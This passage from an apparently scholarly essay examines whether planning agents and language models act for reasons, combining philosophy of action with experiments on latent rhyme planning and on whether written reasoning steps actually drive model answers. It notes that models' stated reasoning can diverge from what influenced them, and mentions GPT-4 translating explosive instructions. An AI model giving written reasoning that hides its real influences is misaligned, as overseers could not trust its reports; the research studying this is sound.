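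They then kept the text the same and replaced only the network's activity at the words stating the step with activity recorded while the model was stating the other item. The answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they made the same change at an unrelated place in the text and 83% when they changed the activity for the original fact in the prompt. The written steps therefore carried most of the information the answer depended on. The 11-point gap between editing the text and changing the activity at the step suggests that tests which only edit text overstate how much the model normally uses a step, perhaps because an edit leaves a visible inconsistency the model has to deal with.

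For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was only 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. The written steps mattered less on harder problems, the reverse of Jia and Mu's result. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so neither pattern is a general rule. Both also used small models, so their figures may not hold for the much more capable ones now in use.

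### Plans that the model does not write out

A language model can also plan what it will write later without writing the plan out. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives the example of a line ending in "fright", which a model might follow with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The model could wait until the end of the line to choose "night", or it could choose the rhyme in advance and write the line to fit it.

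As in the Sokoban studies, reading the coming rhyme with a probe does not show that the network uses it. *Where's the Plan?* therefore uses a stricter test. Researchers replace the network's activity with activity from a poem that has a different rhyme, then check whether the line ends with that poem's rhyme.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports interventions of this kind. The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between poems with different rhymes and added it to the network at the end of the first line. In every model they tested, this steered the rhyme at the end of the second line. Even the smallest models showed some planning, though it was weaker than in large ones. A similar intervention at the end of a question could steer the answer.

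The models hold information about a later word and use it when they reach that word. In Bush and colleagues' terms, they form something like a plan and act on it. Steering a rhyme shows that a model can do part of its preparation outside its written reasoning, so an answer with no written steps may still come from more than habit. It does not show that the models compared several endings and judged where each would lead.

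## What it takes to respond to a reason

Experiments can show that an action depends on the current value of its outcome, on a plan, or on steps the agent wrote down first. Concluding from this that the agent responded to a reason also requires an account of what responding to a reason involves. Philosophers disagree about this, and their accounts suggest different tests.

### Three kinds of reason

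A normative reason is a fact that favours an action, even if no one acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a motivating reason as a consideration that the agent takes to favour the action and that guides her in acting. An explanatory reason is anything that helps to explain why the agent acted, whether or not she knew about it.

Field (2019), in a review of Susanne Mantel's *Determined by Reasons*, repeats an example in which the normative, motivating and explanatory reasons for an action differ. A horror film is on, and a child it would scare is coming into the room. Finn turns the film off, but only because he enjoys annoying Lisa. The child's arrival is a normative reason to turn it off. Finn's motivating reason is that doing so will annoy Lisa. If he is more spiteful than usual because he slept badly, the bad night is an explanatory reason,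 although he never considers it and it does not count in favour of any action.

Finn does what the normative reason favours, but only by luck. If Lisa had hated the film, he would have left it on and the child would have been scared. Field points out that we might have praised him for turning it off until we learned why he did it.

Acting on the right fact is not enough to respond to a reason either. A review of Mantel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Paul, whose hunger is a normative reason to give him something to eat. One person might feed Paul because he is hungry, while another might eat a sandwich in front of him because he is hungry, to make him suffer more. Both act on the same fact, but it favours only feeding him.

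The reviewer concludes that there is just one kind of reason for action, which people can act on well or badly. Mantel holds that normative reasons are facts in the world, while motivating reasons are the contents of an agent's thoughts. In another review of *Determined by Reasons*, Littlejohn illustrates Mantel's argument with a cook who would pour a liquid into a pot on hearing that it is water, but might hesitate on hearing that it is H₂O. The two thoughts differ, though the same fact makes both true. Littlejohn is not sure that this proves much. "Water boils at 100 degrees because it is H₂O" also seems to explain more than "because it is water", and nobody infers from this that something mental makes water boil. On either view, an account of responding to reasons has to explain what connects the fact to the action.

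### Belief and desire as causes

In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that an agent acts for a reason when a desire and a belief cause the action and make it sensible from the agent's point of view. Suppose Finn wants to annoy Lisa and believes that turning off the film will do it. He also has a mild wish to protect the child, and he turns off the film. Either wish would make sense of his action, so the one he acted on must be the one that caused it. To test whether a particular wish caused the action, we would find out whether he would still have turned off the film without that wish.

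Davidson himself described a case that passes this test but should not. A climber is holding another man on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that she unintentionally loosens her grip and he falls. As Brewer puts it, her belief and desire give her a reason to let go, and her letting go depends on them, but they are not why she does it.

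Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The theory that grew out of Davidson's work requires the right mental states to cause the action "in the right way". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, deviant causal chains are the most serious problem for this theory. The difficulty is to explain what the right way is without simply saying that the agent acts for the reason.

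An agent whose belief leads it to think before acting may still not be responding to the reason that the belief gives it. Field quotes an example from Mantel in which an earthquake has buried Bob under his house, and he knows that he can save his life only by screaming. This makes him wonder whether his life is worth saving. He remembers failing a job interview, becomes furious and screams. His belief gave him a reason to scream and caused him to scream, but its content had nothing to do with why he screamed.

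### Mantel's competence account

Mantel replaces "in the right way" with the idea of a competence, a reliable disposition to get something right. Littlejohn illustrates her account with Agnes, who has promised to make breakfast and butters the toast. She acts for the normative reason that she promised if buttering the toast manifests three competences together:

- an epistemic competence to form accurate beliefs about facts such as promises
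- a volitional competence through which those beliefs motivate her to do what the facts favour
- an executional competence to do what she is motivated to do

The climber's slipping grip manifests no executional competence, and Bob's anger manifests no volitional competence concerned with staying alive. The account also covers someone who reasons well but for the wrong purpose. Anna gives her friend Bill a present because it is his birthday, but the birthday matters to her only because Bill lends money that day to people who bring presents, and she wants a new bicycle. She correctly believes that it is his birthday, and she does what that fact favours. But it favours giving a present because Bill is her friend, not because she can borrow money from him.

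This suggests testing a range of related cases. If Agnes has the competence, she should also keep other promises, and she should stop making breakfast if her family releases her from this one. Anna should fail when Bill's birthday no longer makes him generous. Agnes does not need to tell herself that promises are reasons. On Mantel's account, people can act for a normative reason either by reflecting on what they ought to do or through inclinations that follow the relevant facts.

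An account that requires a standing disposition has trouble with sudden insight. Field imagines someone who walks past the same homeless man every day without ever thinking of his situation as a reason to help. One day the look in the man's eyes makes the person see it as one, and they give him money. Mantel could reply that the disposition was there all along but masked, but Field objects that this leaves out what the person has just learned. The Notre Dame review raises a similar objection, and adds that a disposition to do what reasons favour is too close to the action it is supposed to explain. The objection also matters for experiments, because if responding to a reason requires a competence, one correct choice can never establish that the agent has that competence, however the agent made the choice.

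Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, questions Mantel's claim that her account is not causal. On Mantel's view, a reliable sign of a belief can trigger the volitional competence in place of the belief itself. Cunningham imagines Cassidy, who is so ashamed of breaking promises that she represses her beliefs about them. Her analyst has told her that a repressed promise makes her right eye twitch. When her eye twitches, she finds a lunch date in her diary, works out that she must believe she promised to go, and goes. Mantel's account would let this count as a response to the promise, but Cunningham doubts that it is, because Cassidy cannot use a repressed belief in her reasoning. If the belief itself has to trigger the motivation, Mantel's account becomes a version of the causal theory, with competences to rule out the deviant cases.

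### Fischer and Ravizza's reasons-responsive mechanisms

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask when a person is morally responsible for an action. They identify the mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible urge, and consider what the same mechanism would do if the reasons were different, rather than looking for a particular belief and desire.

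Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism that produces an action, rather than the whole person, because of a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose a neuroscientist has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him cheat in an exam if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to cheat anyway, so the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza can agree that he is, because the device played no part in his decision, and without its interference his deliberation could have responded to a good reason not to cheat.

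*Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) describes an account that requires the mechanism behind an action to be regularly receptive to reasons and weakly reactive to them. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and it is regular if it follows an understandable pattern. For example, someone who would see a ticket price of $1,000 as a good enough reason to stay at home should also see $2,000 as one. Reactivity is the ability to act on those reasons. Weak reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the mechanism faces a sufficient reason to do something else and does it for that reason.

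The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that weak reactivity is too weak a condition. In his example, a man is so afraid of going out that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he recognises how strong a reason he has to attend. He would leave the house only if it were on fire. That one possible reaction satisfies the condition, but it hardly shows that he could have acted on his reason to go to the wedding.

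The test also doesn't show which reason moved Finn in this case. His ordinary way of making decisions might well lead him to turn off a film for a child's sake when Lisa is not there. It would then be responsive to reasons in many cases, including reasons of this kind, even though only the prospect of annoying Lisa moved him this time.

### A single explanation for reason and action

Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, argues that two facts are connected by more than accident if one explanation covers both and does not break down into separate explanations of each. On this account, an action is a response to a reason if the reason gives a rational explanation of the action that cannot be split up in this way. Heering argues that what would happen in other cases is the wrong test of whether an action is a response to a reason.

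In a simpler example of Cunningham's, Cassidy has promised to meet a friend for lunch and goes, but only because she is hungry. Her promise explains why she ought to go but has nothing to do with why she goes, so it is a coincidence that she does what she ought to do. If the promise moved her to go, it would help explain both why she ought to go and why she does.

The account covers the person who suddenly decides to help the homeless man, because it depends only on what explains this action and requires no earlier disposition. It also explains why the device in Jones's brain is irrelevant. But it needs the word "rational" to exclude the climber, since the danger of holding the rope explains both why letting go would help her and why she lets go. An account of this kind must therefore still specify which explanations are rational, much as Davidson had to specify which causes are the right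 ones.

The disagreement between Heering and those who look at other cases matters less for the evidence researchers need. An action alone doesn't show what explains it, so researchers have to change the facts and see whether the action changes. This is true even if what the agent does in other cases is only evidence that it responded to a reason, and not what makes its action a response. Researchers can also change part of the process directly, as Bush and colleagues did when they altered the plans inside the Sokoban network.

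### Taking a consideration as a reason

An agent could meet the conditions described so far without thinking of the reason as a reason. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, requires more for what he calls actions done for reasons. The agent must be aware of the consideration as a reason, which means seeing how it could justify the action, and must act partly because of that awareness.

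Butterfill's argument starts with Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah may like lilies in particular or flowers of any kind, and both facts could count in favour of buying them. Butterfill argues that believing one of these facts and acting on that belief is not enough to make it Ashwin's reason. In a second example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him and gives her special treatment because he believes she is rich. He also believes that favouritism doesn't impress rich people, so he doesn't see her wealth as a reason to favour her, even though his belief about it leads him to do so.

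A defender of Davidson could say that Richard is another deviant case, in which the belief is the wrong kind of cause. Butterfill thinks this only restates the problem, because for an agent whose mind determines his reasons, the right kind of cause is one that works through his appreciation of the reason. Mantel's alternative is volitional competence, which requires sensitivity to what a fact favours but no thought about justification. The Richard case shows that acting on a belief is not enough for responding to a reason, but it does not by itself show that the agent must have a concept of a reason.

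In Butterfill's sense, agents can be aware of their reasons without attending to them, as long as they could explain the action if asked, without having to work the explanation out. People often act sensibly without being able to do this. Someone who starts running on seeing the last bus about to leave may not know whether they hope to reach it in time or hope that the driver will see them and wait. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective". They serve a purpose, and there are good reasons for them, but the agent is not aware of those reasons.

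### Criteria for animals

Animals cannot tell us what they believe, so in 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions for explaining an animal's action by beliefs and desires: the animal must know what the action leads to, and it must want that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Dolan and Dayan use the same two conditions to define deliberative control. Researchers test for them by changing what the action causes and what the outcome is worth, as *Hierarchical Action Control* describes.

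Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, require, in terms close to Davidson's, that an action come from a rational interaction between a desire and a belief about what the action causes. Their example of behaviour that fails this requirement is a pigeon that had learned that a visual signal came before food and pecked at the signal. The pigeon was then put on an omission schedule, in which each peck cancelled the food. Because the signal no longer came before food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The food then returned, which made the signal attractive again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

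Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might keep believing that its approach brings food, since it still gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon gets the food by not pecking, and that this success restores the pecking. An association between the signal and the food could produce that pattern, but a belief that pecking causes food could not rationally do so.

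They also warn that an action may depend on a desire even if it does not change when a researcher tries to change the desire. For example, thirst increases a rat's desire for sugar solution, and so changes how often it presses a lever that delivers the solution, only if the rat has previously had the solution while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this could see no change in the rat's pressing and wrongly conclude that it did not depend on any desire.

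A behaviour can suit an animal's natural surroundings without being a response to a reason, because evolution can make a fixed response look rational in the situations that shaped it. Heyes and Dickinson therefore want tests in situations where the usual connection between action and outcome no longer holds, and where only the individual animal's processes could produce the right response.

### A formal definition of intention

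Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn a similar idea into a definition that also applies to artificial agents. They define the intention with which an agent acts by the outcomes that make it choose that action. In the simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome o with action a if another action a′ would become at least as good for the agent on the assumption that a′ also caused o:

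U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

U is the agent's expected utility, a number for how good it expects the result to be for it. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, which also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance money adds 10 to his utility, losing the garage subtracts 4, and he does not care about the car. Setting the fire then has a utility of 10 − 4 = 6, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If he would receive the money anyway, doing nothing would have a utility of 10, which is more than he gets from the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still have a utility of 0, which is less than he gets from the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

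An agent may also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 to her and the gift costs 4, so that giving is worth 9 − 4 = 5. Keeping her money would be worth 3 if she received one benefit anyway, so she would still prefer to give, but it would be worth 6 if she received two. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would remove the agent's preference if she received them without acting. Here any two of the benefits form such a set, so each benefit belongs to at least one. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives if she gives, belongs to none, because leaving it out of a set never makes a difference.

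This definition uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which researchers seldom know. Ward and colleagues give a second version that uses only behaviour. Researchers guarantee the outcome and check whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would act optimally under any change to its environment and chooses the original action over the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

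The behavioural version has been applied to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it.

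A test with the language model GPT-4 shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge, because its behaviour changed when the user was certain to have it anyway. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. A change in behaviour is evidence of intention only if the intervention changes nothing else that matters to the agent.

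The definition concerns motivating reasons, which need not be good ones. Bob's intention to collect the money satisfies it even if nothing counts in favour of arson. To apply the definition to normative reasons, one would also have to ask whether the agent pursued the outcome because of the facts that make it worth pursuing.

### Four cases

The accounts give different results for four agents: a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is cold, a rat that stops pressing a lever after its food loses its value, the distracted driver who turns towards an old address, and Finn, if he later tells Lisa that he turned off the film for the child. The table gives each account's likely answer on whether these agents respond to the cold, the food's lower value, the change of address and the child's arrival, respectively. The last row applies the behavioural definition of intention, which concerns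 outcomes rather than responses to reasons.

| Account | Thermostat | Rat | Driver | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's belief and desire | No, it has neither | Yes, if rats have beliefs and desires | No, the turn conflicts with the driver's belief | No, another desire caused the action |
| Mantel's competences | No, it has no beliefs | Yes, if it has all three competences | No, the competence is not at work | No, he acts only to annoy Lisa |
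| Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism | No, it recognises no reasons | It reacts, but recognises few kinds of reason | Depends on what the mechanism is | The mechanism may pass even though this action was not a response |
| Unified explanation | Only if the explanation need not be rational | Yes, if the food's value rationally explains the change | No, past repetition explains the turn | No, the child and the action have separate explanations |
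| Awareness of a reason as a reason | No | No | No | No, the thought came afterwards |
| Belief and desire criteria | No, it represents no outcome | Yes, if it also notices when pressing stops working | No | Yes for annoying Lisa, no for protecting the child |
| Behavioural intention | Intends a warm room | Needs a test with guaranteed food | No, if guaranteeing the outcome leaves the turn unchanged | Intends to annoy Lisa |

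The thermostat passes the behavioural test because it would not turn on the heating if a second heater kept the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that better fit the description of a rational agent. Some philosophers would go further and attribute beliefs and desires to any system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of Davidson's theory also require the right internal states. A thermostat has a single switch that links temperature to heating, and it does not combine a belief about what the heating does with a desire for warmth.

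The mechanism behind the driver's turn is hard to identify. If it is the driver's general ability to find the way home, a driver using it would recognise a change of address and normally react to it. If it is a habit triggered by the familiar junction, a driver acting on it might still stop for a red light but would not take the move into account. Fischer and Ravizza's test gives a different answer for each description, and the turn itself doesn't show which is correct.

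Finn's later explanation is a rationalisation, meaning a reason that someone gives for an action but that did not move them to do it. He may be lying, or he may sincerely believe it. Philosophers also say that a belief and a desire "rationalise" an action when they make it sensible, which does not imply that the agent invented anything. Finn's explanation is hard to expose as a rationalisation in the first sense because the child's arrival really was a reason to do what he did. The way to check is to ask what he would have done if the child had stayed away, or if Lisa had not cared. The experiments that give language models a hint and then examine their written reasoning test for the same gap between a stated reason and an actual influence.

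People can also work out a reason afterwards without inventing it. Butterfill describes Ayesha, who, to her own surprise, kisses Tom to console him. She knows her purpose but not why a kiss should console him, and she has to work this out as she would if explaining someone else's action. Her explanation may be correct. If she then keeps kissing him in light of it, she is acting for a reason in Butterfill's demanding sense, though she was not when she began.

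The accounts disagree most about the rat. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which would exclude the rat. Others attribute beliefs and desires to an animal when these states best explain its behaviour, but according to the encyclopedia, a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain as much as a desire.

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a reward it has become averse to may not be acting out of habit. In an experiment that Butterfill describes, a rat that has become averse to sugar solution presses for it as vigorously as before, and stops only after encountering the solution again. Butterfill interprets the continued pressing as purposive action by a rat that has not yet discovered its aversion. To distinguish this from habit, researchers could let the rat taste the solution away from the lever. If it then pressed less from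 the start, that would show that an outdated desire had controlled the earlier pressing. If it kept pressing, habit would be the better explanation. An undiscovered aversion is a less likely explanation of Adams's 1982 results, in which rats kept pressing after long training but not after short training.

Even if the rat passed every test of belief and desire, Butterfill would deny that it acts for a reason, because it cannot consider whether anything justifies pressing the lever. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons of its own without conceptual reasoning, although conceptual reasoning extends beyond the subject's immediate surroundings and needs. Their views are closer than they seem, since Butterfill also describes rats as "responsive to reasons, but never knowingly". If responding to a reason only means acting because of a fact that favours the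 action, a rat could do so without the more sophisticated awareness Butterfill requires.

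## Whether planning agents respond to reasons

If a rat can respond to reasons without knowing it, perhaps a program can too. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in several forms. He argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the most basic form, and that those which search forward through a model are capable of a form that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

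### Butlin's argument

The account of agency behind this claim comes from an earlier paper, Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Put together, the two papers suggest an argument with five premises:

1. An agent is something that has learned to produce outputs because of what those outputs lead to.
2. Reinforcement learners learn in this way.
3. Some of them also predict what their possible actions would lead to, evaluate the results and choose accordingly.
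4. In doing so, they represent and act on facts that favour their actions, given their goals.
5. To act on such facts is to act for reasons.

Reinforcement learners of this kind therefore act for reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung quotes the central claim that these systems act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals".

Butlin develops his definition of an agent by correcting one from the philosopher Fred Dretske. He illustrates Dretske's account with a bird that learns to peck at red pellets. Its pecking counts as an action because an internal state that indicates red pellets causes it, and because the bird learned this connection partly because of what the state indicates. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, would also meet Dretske's definition. Training gives AlexNet an internal pattern that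 indicates pandas and leads to the answer "panda", but the program has no goal. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and its training supplies the correct label every time.

A reinforcement learner receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. To do well, it has to learn that some actions are worth taking for what they make possible later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. A Q-learner has it because its updates carry value back from a reward to earlier steps. A model-based learner has it too. Butlin's example is R-Max, which stores what it has learned about transitions and rewards in separate tables and searches a fixed number of steps ahead.

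Both kinds of learner are therefore agents, and Butlin further claims that those that search respond to reasons. In a search, the model supplies a fact, such as that the right turn leads to water, and the evaluation makes that fact count for or against turning right. To show why an agent needs both, Butlin's 2022 paper uses the example of a chatbot that can predict how a user would reply to each message it might send. The chatbot could use these predictions to choose a message for its later effects only if it could also evaluate the conversations that would follow, and used both abilities in choosing.

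*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives the model an even larger role by defining agency itself as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. Under that definition, a Q-learner is not an agent.

The phrase "given their goals" limits what Butlin's argument can show. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. Turning a knob serves his goal, yet he seems to have no reason to turn it. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, Butlin used this case in 2024 to argue that representing a goal is not enough for having a desire. A planner may be like Radioman. Its search can show that it acts because of facts about what serves its goal, but those facts are normative reasons only if the goal gives it a reason to act.

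### Railton on evaluative modelling

The philosopher Peter Railton reached a related view by thinking about emotion. In 2017 he argued that our ability to act for reasons rests on the affective system, the parts of the brain that handle emotion and reward. This system models situations, actions and outcomes and evaluates them, and deliberation builds on the result. Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Comment*, set out four problems that Railton thinks any theory of acting for a reason must solve:

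- **Deviant causal chains.** An agent's reasons can cause the movement they favour in the wrong way, as when the climber's thought makes her lose her grip.
- **Regress.** Someone who acts for a reason uses it to guide what they do. If this guiding is itself something they do for a reason, it needs guidance as well, and so on without end.
- **Response without deliberation.** People often respond to reasons without deliberating, as when someone runs for the last bus.
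- **Rationalisation.** Unconscious states can guide behaviour that people later explain in some other way, so a theory has to separate the real reason from the invented one.

Evaluative modelling helps most with regress and with undeliberated action. The planner at the junction compares the two turns without first deciding, for some further reason, to compare them. A similar process could run quickly and unconsciously in someone who sees the bus about to leave. When someone rationalises an action, the real reason would be whatever the evaluation used, even if the person later gives a different one. Deviant chains are harder, because the climber's evaluation of letting go may itself unnerve her. The theory must add that the evaluation controls the movement rather than just starting it.

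Hochstetter and Wong reply that the four problems assume a theory like Davidson's, in which mental states cause bodily movements. Philosophers who see action as the exercise of an agent's capacities would reject at least the problems of deviant chains and regress. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, who see agency as practical reasoning, would probably reject all four.

Hochstetter and Wong doubt that the affective system could solve these problems alone, even if the problems are genuine. An explanation of how a reason produces the right movement must also include the motor system, which plans and controls movements. Emotions can also affect behaviour without an evaluation directing the action. A frightened person may freeze, with stiff muscles, a slower heartbeat and sharper attention that prepares them to respond.

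They also ask why model-based control should belong only to the affective system. This is a problem for Railton's claim about emotion, but it is compatible with Butlin's claim about machines, since a system without emotions might do the same modelling.

### Agency in degrees

Railton has since applied similar ideas to AI. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to some degree. An agent represents its surroundings and its options, has goals, works out the expected value of its options and chooses between them. It also plans, monitors itself, learns when results differ from its expectations, and does all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and dodges threats has a low agency profile because it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room also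 has a low profile.

AlphaZero has several of these capacities to a greater degree. Chai and Railton note that it developed a complex evaluative model of the game by playing against itself, which allowed it to find entirely new moves. It therefore has, within a single board game, something like the modelling that Railton considers central to acting for a reason. But Chai and Railton also list capacities of more sophisticated agency, including self-reflection and regulating one's behaviour by norms.

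Dung's account has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A basic chatbot has little autonomy because it acts only when someone prompts it, and little efficacy because it only produces text.

Dung uses these distinctions to argue against Butlin. Psychologists use the term "goal-directed control" for choosing actions with a model and an evaluation, so Dung counts this as a high degree of goal-directedness. Dung treats acting for reasons as a separate dimension, and proposes that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them.

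A planner might meet Dung's conditions for belief. The information must be structured, respond to new evidence and be separate enough from motivation to combine with different goals. For example, the animal at the junction can use its record that left leads to food whether it is hungry or full. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based learners might have beliefs in this sense. Reflection is the greater obstacle, but Dung leaves open whether a system could make its reasons its own in some simpler way. His proposal therefore gives only a sufficient condition, and the fact that ordinary planners do not meet it does not refute Butlin.

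*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also accept or reject its own attitudes, and a rational agent can ask whether they are justified. A planner that fits Butlin's description could be at most an intentional agent, unless it had abilities besides search.

### Calculation without grasp

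Dung has another motive for requiring more than search. When a person reaches for a cup, the motor system may compare the predicted results of several arm movements and select one that avoids a bottle. The person need not be aware of this or able to reflect on it. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for a reason, the person would count as curving their arm in exactly that way for a reason. According to Butterfill, an unreflective agent cares only about the outcome, while one who acts for reasons in the demanding sense is also in a position to care whether the action is reasonable.

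The best reply is that the motor calculation serves an aim that comes from elsewhere in the person, whereas a planner's search settles what the whole agent does. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems on similar grounds, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over many steps. Requiring the agent to judge separately that a consideration is a reason could also restart the regress, if it had to make that judgement for a reason. The requirement would also imply that rats don't respond to reasons, and that people don't in much of what they do without reflection. The objection does show that search does not provide Butterfill's kind of awareness, but a planner that turns right because the food has lost its value still does more than act in agreement with a reason.

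Giving a program explicit reasons would not obviously supply the missing awareness. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes giving a reinforcement learner a module that contains normative reasons and an order of priority among them. The module works out the agent's moral obligations and blocks actions that the best reasons do not support. In one example, the agent must choose between waiting in front of a bridge and saving a drowning person. Such a program could apply the reasons it stores as mechanically as the rules of a game. An ability to question whether a consideration counts in a new case would be better evidence that it grasps reasons.

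### Models that are right by accident

A planner can make the right choice by mistake. Suppose the animal at the junction is full, so food is worth 0 and water is worth 4. Its model swaps the outcomes of the two turns, and its record swaps the values of food and water. It calculates that right leads to food worth 4, turns right and finds water. This case does not count against Butlin's argument, because the animal acted on two errors and not on a fact that favours turning right.

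A true belief can also be a matter of luck. Suppose a fault writes "right leads to water" into the memory of an animal that has never turned right. The entry is true and the animal acts on it, but the water's location does not explain why the entry is there. On Mantel's account, the animal did not use a competence for forming accurate beliefs. On Heering's, no single explanation connects the reason with the action.

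Butlin can answer by requiring the agent to have learned its model from the environment. If the animal once turned right and found water, the water's location helps explain both why turning right is a good idea and why the animal does it. Researchers could test this by moving the water, letting the animal explore, and checking whether its choice changes. If someone moved the animal to a different maze with the same layout, its model would still be true, but only by luck, because the animal learned it elsewhere. People also sometimes act on beliefs that are true by luck, and this does not stop them from responding to reasons on other occasions.

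### The chess program

A traditional chess program predicts where its moves lead, evaluates the resulting positions and picks the best move. Counting this as acting for reasons may seem to set the standard too low. Butlin (2022) argues that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is not enough for agency. A program whose rules and scoring formula both came from programmers has not learned to act for the sake of later results. AlphaZero's designers also gave it the rules, but it learned from its own games how to evaluate positions and which moves to consider, so it probably qualifies.

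This answer makes a program's history very important. Suppose programmers happened to write a scoring formula that gave every position the same value as AlphaZero's network. The two programs could run identical searches and play identical moves, yet only AlphaZero would be an agent. Butlin accepts consequences of this kind. He denies that a network is an agent if it has learned to copy a reinforcement learner's moves from labelled examples, because its own training was not sensitive to where the moves lead. The worry about accidental truth does not support treating the handwritten program differently from AlphaZero, since its rules are correct because its programmers knew chess. The handwritten program differs in that it depends on their knowledge.

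Another answer is to accept that the chess program responds to reasons and use the graded accounts to explain how limited its response is. Dung lists a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness; it responds to facts about one board in pursuit of one goal. This answer seems better when the question is about reasons, because what a move responds to depends on the process that selected it, and the two programs select their moves in the same way.

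### What the search leaves out

A search can take into account only what the planner's model represents. Suppose an injured animal is lying in the left-hand passage of the maze, but the designers left injuries out of the model. The injury is a reason to go left and help, but the planner could not discover it however long it searched. One could object that the designers have already decided what counts as a reason, and that the planner only calculates how to act on it.

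Planning agents, like people, cannot respond to reasons they are unable to represent, but missing one reason does not show that an agent fails to respond to others. Designers do not have to choose what a planner represents, since some planners, such as MuZero, learn their own hidden states. MuZero's training objective then limits what it represents, so it would take an injury into account only if the injury affected the score.

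Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that a system governed by norms must treat some actions as impermissible whatever their benefits, and must stop when it detects that it is about to take one. A system that maximises a single score can only treat a violation as a penalty to be weighed against gains. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 100, the system will break it for a gain of 101. According to Sarma, making the penalty infinite would not help, because the system would still be maximising. Sarma's main target is language models trained on human preferences, but the argument would also apply to a planner that maximises total reward.

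But many reasons can be traded off. A thirsty traveller has a reason to stop for a drink and perhaps a better one to catch the train, and an agent without absolute limits could respond to both. Designers can also remove forbidden actions before the search compares the rest, as the module in *Acting for the Right Reasons* does. Sarma would probably call this following a rule, since a norm has to guide behaviour even in situations that no rule anticipated. This leaves the narrower claim that maximisers cannot respond to absolute prohibitions.

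Even the narrower claim assumes that maximisation determines everything the system does. A language model usually does not calculate a reward for each possible answer when it runs. Training adjusted its weights to earn reward, but that does not establish what the weights now compute.

### Built-in search, learned planning and written reasoning

Butlin's argument gives different results for MuZero, for the network that learned to plan in Sokoban, and for a language model that reasons in words before it acts.

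| | MuZero | Sokoban network | Reasoning language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it learned to act for later results? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its training included suitable reinforcement learning |
| Does it predict what its actions lead to? | Yes, with a learned model | Yes, at least for movements on the board | It can do so in writing |
| Does it choose by evaluating the results? | Yes | It drops blocked routes, but may not compare what the others are worth | It can write a comparison, but its choice may not depend on it |
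| Can it assess whether something is a reason? | No sign of this | No sign of this | It can write such an assessment |

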